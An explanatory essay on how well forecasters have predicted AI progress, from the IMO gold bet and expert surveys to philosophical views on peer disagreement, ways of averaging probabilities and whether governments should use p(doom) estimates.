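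Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a separate forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters again underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Feedback alone was evidently not enough to correct their forecasts, and the researchers may have better understood why the first year's forecasts had failed.

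### Were worried people more accurate?

The institute also divided participants in its tournament into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the worried participants nor the sceptics can therefore cite their overall record as a reason to believe them about extinction.

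This was a weak test, though, because most of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI. On the four AI results, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters and also more worried about extinction from AI. But the two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that accurate people are more worried.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The respondents were recruited mostly through social media and an AI newsletter. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030.

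The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated performance on a test of fixing software bugs (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%).

They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Although they expected AI to transform the world soon, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

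In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. One year of benchmark results apparently can't show which view is right, since someone can predict rising scores correctly and still doubt that they are good evidence about replacing human workers. The survey had no comparison group of people unconcerned about AI, so it can't show whether worry makes forecasts better or worse.

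### The Olympiad forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both worry about AI, but they have long disagreed about how suddenly it will become powerful. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer event on which their predictions would differ. They chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest.

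Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in February 2022, Christiano explained what each outcome would show.

In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. A prediction market on the question eventually paid out for yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

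Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by 2 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two equally, and who treated the bet as a fair test of their views, would now place two-thirds of that trust in Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

But Yudkowsky also thought that AI would probably fail. His Brier score for this forecast is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The 2 to 1 ratio also probably favours Yudkowsky too much. Christiano pointed out that neither had thought about the question for more than a few hours, and that it had little bearing on their deeper dispute over whether AI progress will be gradual. One reader suggested that an observer should shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of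 only about 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

Even at 2 to 1, a reader who started at 100 to 1 against Yudkowsky's view would need to see him win about seven independent bets like this in a row before considering the two views equally likely. The two men had trouble finding even one. They also looked for an outcome Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he would risk a large loss too, but found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be resolved "before the end of days".

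Christiano said that if an AI won a gold medal, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Such commitments are useful because other people can check whether the forecaster keeps them.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) checked their median forecasts six and a half years later. By his count, AI had publicly managed 10 of the tasks, while the forecasts implied about 9.

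The forecasters' Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. They therefore judged the overall pace well. They were less accurate about particular tasks, because AI improved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Their median estimate was ten years for writing good Python code and four years for beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds. By the time of Levermore's check, AI could write good Python code but had not beaten the best Angry Birds players.

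A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison shows that the researchers gained little from distinguishing between tasks. This is partly because Levermore's method rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%. Six of the 24 tasks he recorded at 10% came true.

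The form of the question also affects the score, so similar people can look prescient or badly wrong depending on which version is scored. Levermore used answers from researchers who named the year by which AI would have a given probability of being able to do a task. Others gave the probability for a given year instead, which usually produces later forecasts. Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2023. Researchers who named years expected machines to surpass people at every task in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities expected it in 34.

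The clearest underestimate was in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by about 2050 AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

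This may not meet the survey's definition, which required the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year of trying. Even if AI needs several more years to solve such a problem without human help, that would still be well before 2050.

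A looser question leaves less room for argument. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of specialists called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The 277 experts answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). About a year later, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

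The experts gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, which put them on the right side of 50%, but it happened surprisingly early. If they thought it equally likely in each remaining year, their forecast implied only about a 6% chance in the first twelve months.

### How the expert panel has changed its mind

LEAP's members have since raised their expectations slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the institute, for the first time, repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040. The panel answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

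Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answers by no more than one point.

The same survey produced a widely quoted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave 2050 on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same assumption. The institute gives no earlier answers to this question, so the dates can't show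 whether the panel now expects AGI sooner than it used to.

One of the panel's near-term forecasts looked likely to be too low before the survey had closed. When the survey opened, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, as measured by METR. The median expert expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the panel expected by December had already happened.

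Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts on this measure. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. Readers who automatically adjust superforecasters' AI forecasts towards faster progress may therefore be correcting a mistake that superforecasters no longer make. Not all forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. The *AI 2027* forecasters pushed their dates back by years, then brought some of them forward again.

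### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who expected rapid progress in AI have often been closer to the truth than those who did not, particularly about language and mathematics. Some of them also expect catastrophe, but their record is limited evidence for that view because almost all scored forecasts are about what AI can do.

Joseph Carlsmith's six premises show how much of the argument this leaves untested. The scored forecasts bear mainly on whether people can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost. The unexpectedly high revenue of AI companies also supports the premise that people have strong incentives to build them. If a reader became certain of both, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% would rise to

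0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

That is a substantial increase. But if Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad also became certain of both premises and kept their other probabilities, Kokotajlo's result would still be more than 400,000 times Thorstad's. They disagree mostly about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and whether unsafe systems could disempower humanity. None of the forecasts scored so far tests either claim.

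The nearest thing to a test was a set of questions in the 2025 survey about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Forecasters gave a 65% chance that the rating for autonomy would rise from low to medium, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did too. Many had doubted that AI would give meaningful help to people with only basic training. These results make misuse by people look more plausible than the forecasters had thought, but they don't show what an AI would try to do if nobody told it to cause harm.

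Worried forecasters can reply that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to build safe systems, which is a good reason for some extra concern. But different expectations about speed can't explain most of the disagreement, because the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were about as confident as the concerned participants that very capable AI would arrive by 2100.

Accurate forecasts about AI capabilities might still be a sign of good judgement in general. The tournament found no link between accuracy and beliefs about extinction, but it had few AI questions. The institute hopes to learn more from LEAP. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its plan to identify the members who prove most accurate about AI's abilities and see what they believe about other subjects. If they turned out to be unusually worried or unusually calm,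 that would be a modest reason to move towards their view, since their record would be based on questions that were resolved quickly.

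## How confident should one be when informed people disagree?

Neither track records nor long discussions have shown who is right about catastrophe, so a reader still has to decide how to respond to the disagreement. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which someone thinks carefully about a question and then learns that another person, about as well informed and as able to judge it, has reached a different answer. Philosophers call this other person an epistemic peer, and they disagree about how much a peer's opinion should count.

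### Moving towards a peer

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. Christensen thinks they should consider the two answers about equally likely. The friend who got $43 can't use that answer as proof that the other made a mistake, since that assumes what they disagree about.

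Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view and defends it with an example. Two people who consider each other equally good judges watch many close horse races but never learn the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After 20 disagreements, that person should be about 95% sure of having been right more often than the other. They would have learned that they were the better judge just from the disagreements, which Elga considers absurd.

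The equal weight view allows people to dismiss some strange answers. If the second friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first can stick to $43. According to Christensen, this is because the first friend has checked the answer against the total, a much more reliable method than mental arithmetic, and the second evidently hasn't.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who holds the equal weight view should become less confident of it, because some able philosophers reject it. That is a problem for people who are certain of the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

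### Does the evidence still count?

The main objection to the equal weight view comes from Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. In one of his cases, two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though one of them had read the evidence correctly. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but the two people say 70% and 90%. Under the same view, they are reasonable once they settle on 80%, even though neither has looked at the evidence again.

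Kelly concludes that people should consider both the original evidence and what their peers conclude from it. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become somewhat less confident if a colleague rejects it, but should not move halfway to the colleague's view, because a valid proof is extremely strong evidence.

People who have misread the evidence usually feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly, so Yudkowsky and LeCun could both accept Kelly's view and each conclude that the other should revise his opinion. But Kelly also thinks that peers' opinions count for more when the original evidence is weak or when many peers have given an opinion. No argument about superhuman AI is as strong as a proof, and many informed people have judged the same arguments differently. Under Kelly's view, people should therefore revise their long-range forecasts nearly as much as they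 should under the equal weight view.

On a narrower claim, such as titotal's algebraic result about the *AI 2027* model, a reader who has followed the algebra has no reason to compromise with someone who denies the result.

Christensen observes that disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people judge it badly, and thinks philosophers should therefore hold many of their views less confidently. The same applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Christensen also accepts that a field may learn faster if its researchers each pursue a favourite idea with more confidence than the evidence justifies. That is a reason to fund stubborn people, as Open Philanthropy did when it supported MIRI's pessimists, but not to believe them.

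### Who is a peer on AI risk?

Elga applies the equal weight view only to disagreements with people one regards as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends with opposite politics who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is intelligent and well informed, but also thinks she is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too and doesn't regard her as a peer on that question, so the equal weight view doesn't tell Ann to move halfway. Elga accepts that, on controversial subjects, people will mostly count as peers those who already share their views.

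People can protect almost any estimate of AI risk from challenge by treating disagreement with it as a sign of incompetence. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying in 2023 that AI doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". If Kokotajlo judges people's competence by their estimates, low estimates can never count as evidence against his own. A sceptic who dismisses everyone above 10% as a member of a doomsday cult makes the same mistake.

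Christensen proposes judging the other person's reliability without using the reasoning in dispute. Elga doubts that this is possible when a disagreement is very deep. For example, if Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and Ann sets aside everything connected with it, she no longer has a definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* supports Elga's view and argues that nobody can assess peers impartially.

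AI risk is an easier case than abortion because there is some independent evidence about how well each side judges. Readers can apply Goldman's tests, and neither the accuracy scores from the 2022 tournament nor the discussions in the 2023 study showed that one side had worse judgment. That doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good at judging the risk of catastrophe, but anyone who refuses to treat the other side as peers needs a reason beyond disagreement with its conclusions.

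### Aumann's theorem

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to show that reasonable people can't knowingly disagree. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

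A small example shows how an opinion can reveal hidden evidence. Two researchers both start by giving catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. One privately sees a result that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming, and moves to 25%. The other sees an unrelated result that is half as likely if catastrophe is coming, and moves to about 5%. If they know each other's starting point and know that the two results are independent, each can work out from the other's number how strong the hidden evidence was. The combined odds are

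1/9 × 3 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a probability of about 14%, and both should adopt it, even though neither has described what they saw. This method differs from averaging their estimates. If each had independently moved to 25%, the combined odds would be 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, and both should go up to 50%.

Later work made the theorem harder to dismiss. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain that similar results hold for people who are not perfect reasoners or not quite sure that the other person is honest. They also cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Two ideal reasoners with the same priors who exchange about a thousand bits (roughly one sentence of text) have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than ten percentage points. The sceptics in the 2023 study exchanged far more information than that and hardly changed their views.

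Two ideal reasoners also couldn't predict whether the other's next estimate would be higher or lower than their own latest one. In real debates this is easy, since anyone can predict that LeCun's next estimate of AI risk will be lower than Yudkowsky's.

Cowen and Hanson think people usually disagree because they assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They mention a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this kind of bias in others, so Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest. They mean that people break a rule they expect everyone else to follow, not that people are lying.

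### Why real disputes escape the theorem

The theorem assumes that both people have the same priors, and the two sides of the AI debate apparently don't. The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 study started from different facts about the past. Neither starting point flatters the people who chose it, so self-regard can't fully explain the difference. But an argument that Cowen and Hanson describe applies here too. If someone has a prior only by accident, for example because of which essays they read first, it isn't clear why they should keep it.

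Even people with identical priors can knowingly disagree. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that both people know they share a prior and know that the other updates on evidence correctly. Relaxing any one of the four can allow such disagreement. People in the AI debate seldom know whether they share a prior or whether the other side updates correctly.

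Distrust can also prevent agreement. A commenter discussing the LessWrong post *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* notes that two honest people will fail to converge if one wrongly believes the other is dishonest. For example, someone who thinks AI companies issue warnings as advertising will learn nothing from a sincere warning.

Some people appear to disagree because they are estimating the chances of different events. The book's website quotes two estimates that Paul Christiano gave in 2023, both for the ten years after people build powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future at 46%. If one person quoted the first number and another quoted the second, they might think they disagreed.

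Aumann's theorem doesn't show that the disagreement about AI risk is irrational, but it helps identify what someone has to defend if they keep their estimate after hearing the other side. They need a reason to prefer their own starting assumptions, or to distrust the other person's reasoning or honesty.

### When may an outsider overrule the experts?

Most people who read about AI risk know less than the experts, so they have to decide how far to trust their own judgement. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a doctor and writer on effective altruism, published a defence of epistemic modesty. Lewis distinguishes the view a person would reach alone from the view they should hold all things considered. He argues that in the all-things-considered view, their own conclusion should count no more than that of anyone else equally able to judge, and that if experts broadly agree, an amateur should normally adopt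 their view.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which appeared the same year, argues that outsiders should first ask whether the experts have an incentive to get the answer right. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money from it, whereas central bankers don't personally lose money when their policy is bad. Yudkowsky, who isn't an economist, sided with critics who thought the Bank of Japan should create more money, and he believes events proved them right. He also tried treating his partner's severe winter depression with far more light than an ordinary light box provides. He had found no study that tested this, and he reports that it worked. He advises people to try out their judgement on many such questions and learn from the results.

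AI risk is a hard test for both approaches because there is no expert consensus to follow or reject. The result of Lewis's approach depends on who counts as an expert. The median estimate was below 1% among superforecasters, 5% among machine-learning researchers and 25% at the meeting of AI safety leaders, although the questions differed. A modest reader could adopt any number in that range by choosing which experts to follow. But modesty does rule out the extremes, because no weighted average of those medians comes near Yudkowsky and Soares's 98% or LeCun's "effectively zero".

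Yudkowsky's approach of judging experts by their incentives supports giving little weight to academics' early silence about AI risk. But bad incentives are only a reason to distrust experts, and don't show which alternative is true. Sceptics can use the same argument against safety researchers, many of whom depend on donors who are worried about AI. Yudkowsky could also soon see whether extra light had helped his partner's seasonal depression, while a forecast about 2100 can't be checked soon. An outsider with good reason to distrust every group of experts should become less certain, rather than more confident in their own conclusion.

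### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton has given both kinds of estimate that Lewis describes. In 2024 he said his own estimate of the existential risk from AI was "more than 50%", but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He didn't specify a time period in that remark.

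The book's website quotes only the higher of Hinton's two numbers. ZME Science's account of his BBC Radio 4 interview gives only the lower one, "10% to 20%". Someone who read both pages might think he had changed his mind.

Hinton says he "actually" believes the higher number, which he reaches without considering other people's opinions. On Lewis's view, his real estimate should be the lower one, which takes those opinions into account.

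Hinton may still be giving his own opinion extra weight in the lower number. Suppose the people he knows average 5%. To reach 15%, he has to give his own 50% a weight of about 22%. If he counted himself as one of 20 peers, his weight would be 5% and the result would be about 7%. But he may know many people who are more worried than that, so the example doesn't show that he miscalculated.

Someone deciding what to do usually needs estimates that experts have adjusted for their colleagues' views, but someone collecting opinions needs each expert's estimate before that adjustment. Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50% and nine colleagues each say 5%, for an average of 9.5%. If Hinton reports 15% because he has already allowed for his colleagues' views, those views count twice and the average falls to 6%. If all ten reported an adjusted 9.5%, a reader would see perfect agreement and not learn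 that Hinton's own estimate was 50%.

One commenter on *Ingroup Deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. Another replies that a company founder can sensibly pursue an unlikely idea without misjudging how unlikely it is. The reply is more convincing. A researcher can spend years on a danger because few others are working on it, and still admit that most colleagues may well be right to consider it remote.

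### Two ways to average

Even people who agree to count two opinions equally can get very different results. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 1 and 1 to 99:

√(1 × 1/99) ≈ 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%

The equal weight view doesn't settle how to combine differing opinions. Elga says it does not in general require simple averaging, and Cowen and Hanson note that people can disagree about which "middle" opinion is best.

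The ordinary average makes sense if the reader thinks that one of the two people has the right probability but can't tell which. If 50% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is 25.5%. This method also stays consistent when someone divides catastrophe into types, because the averages for each type add up to the average for the whole, which is generally not true of geometric averages.

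Jaime Sevilla, who now directs Epoch AI, argued for the geometric method in 2021. One of its advantages is that it gives the same result whether people combine their estimates before or after they receive new evidence. Suppose both people learn of a result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to about 67% and 2%, which the geometric method combines into 17%. Updating the combined estimate of 9% also gives 17%. The ordinary average gives 34% if they update before combining and 41% if they combine first. The geometric method is therefore attractive when people will keep receiving the same evidence and agreeing on its strength.

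The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that estimates close to zero have too much influence on it. If the second person says one in a million instead of 1%, the ordinary average barely changes, from 25.5% to 25%, but the geometric result falls from 9% to 0.1%. A single answer of exactly zero brings it to zero, however many other people disagree. This matters for AI risk because some researchers answer 0% in surveys.

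The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, since the most worried respondents can dominate it, as they did in the AI Impacts survey. Anyone who chooses the method after seeing the answers can largely choose the conclusion, so a survey team should state its method in advance or publish both results.

### 241 language models, one answer

Both methods treat the opinions as independent evidence, which they often aren't. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives an extreme example. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

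Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Their close agreement is therefore less impressive than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had investigated the question separately.

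A standard formula shows how little such numbers can add. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 2. Adding thousands more models would not raise it above 2. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure errors about an outcome that hasn't happened.

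More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. But newer models did not give higher estimates, and extra reasoning barely changed the answers. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, a person who asks several chatbots about the risk and gets 10% each time should assume that they are probably repeating the same surveys.

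The formula applies equally to people who took their view of AI risk from the same essays or colleagues. Elga accepts that 99 peers should overwhelm one person's own judgement, but only if they assessed the question independently.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past cases or well-tested theory from which to calculate the risk, so they rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is for such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that stating the result as a number makes a guess look like a measurement. They would prefer governments to choose policies that are useful whether the risk is large or negligible.

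Some researchers who worry about AI risk are just as doubtful about precise estimates. The book's website quotes Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who was asked in 2011 about the chance of a very bad outcome soon after human-level AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Defenders of these probabilities reply that a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a number. If it decides that a safety rule isn't worth the cost, it is acting as though the risk were small. It also often needs only to know whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and society would pay 10,000 times the cost of the rule to avoid a certain catastrophe. The rule is worthwhile if

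0.1 × risk × 10,000 > 1, which means a risk above 0.1%

The median superforecaster, machine-learning researcher and safety leader would all support the rule, so their disagreement doesn't matter. If a stricter rule had the same effect but cost 200 times as much, the threshold would rise to 20%, and only the safety leader would support that rule.

The reply is therefore convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice, but much less so for those that require a great deal, such as halting AI development, where the decision may depend on the numbers that nobody can check. The book's website says that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the field at once. That may be right, but it also depends on how much a shutdown would reduce the risk and what people would lose by it.

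The website makes the better point that a single p(doom) includes a guess about how governments will respond. Someone might say 10% because they expect strict regulation, but would say 30% without it. If a government decided not to regulate because the estimate was only 10%, the same person would then put the risk at 30%. A government considering a policy therefore needs at least two estimates from each forecaster, one assuming that it adopts the policy and one assuming that it doesn't. Forecasters who disagree about the total risk may still agree about how much the policy would change it.
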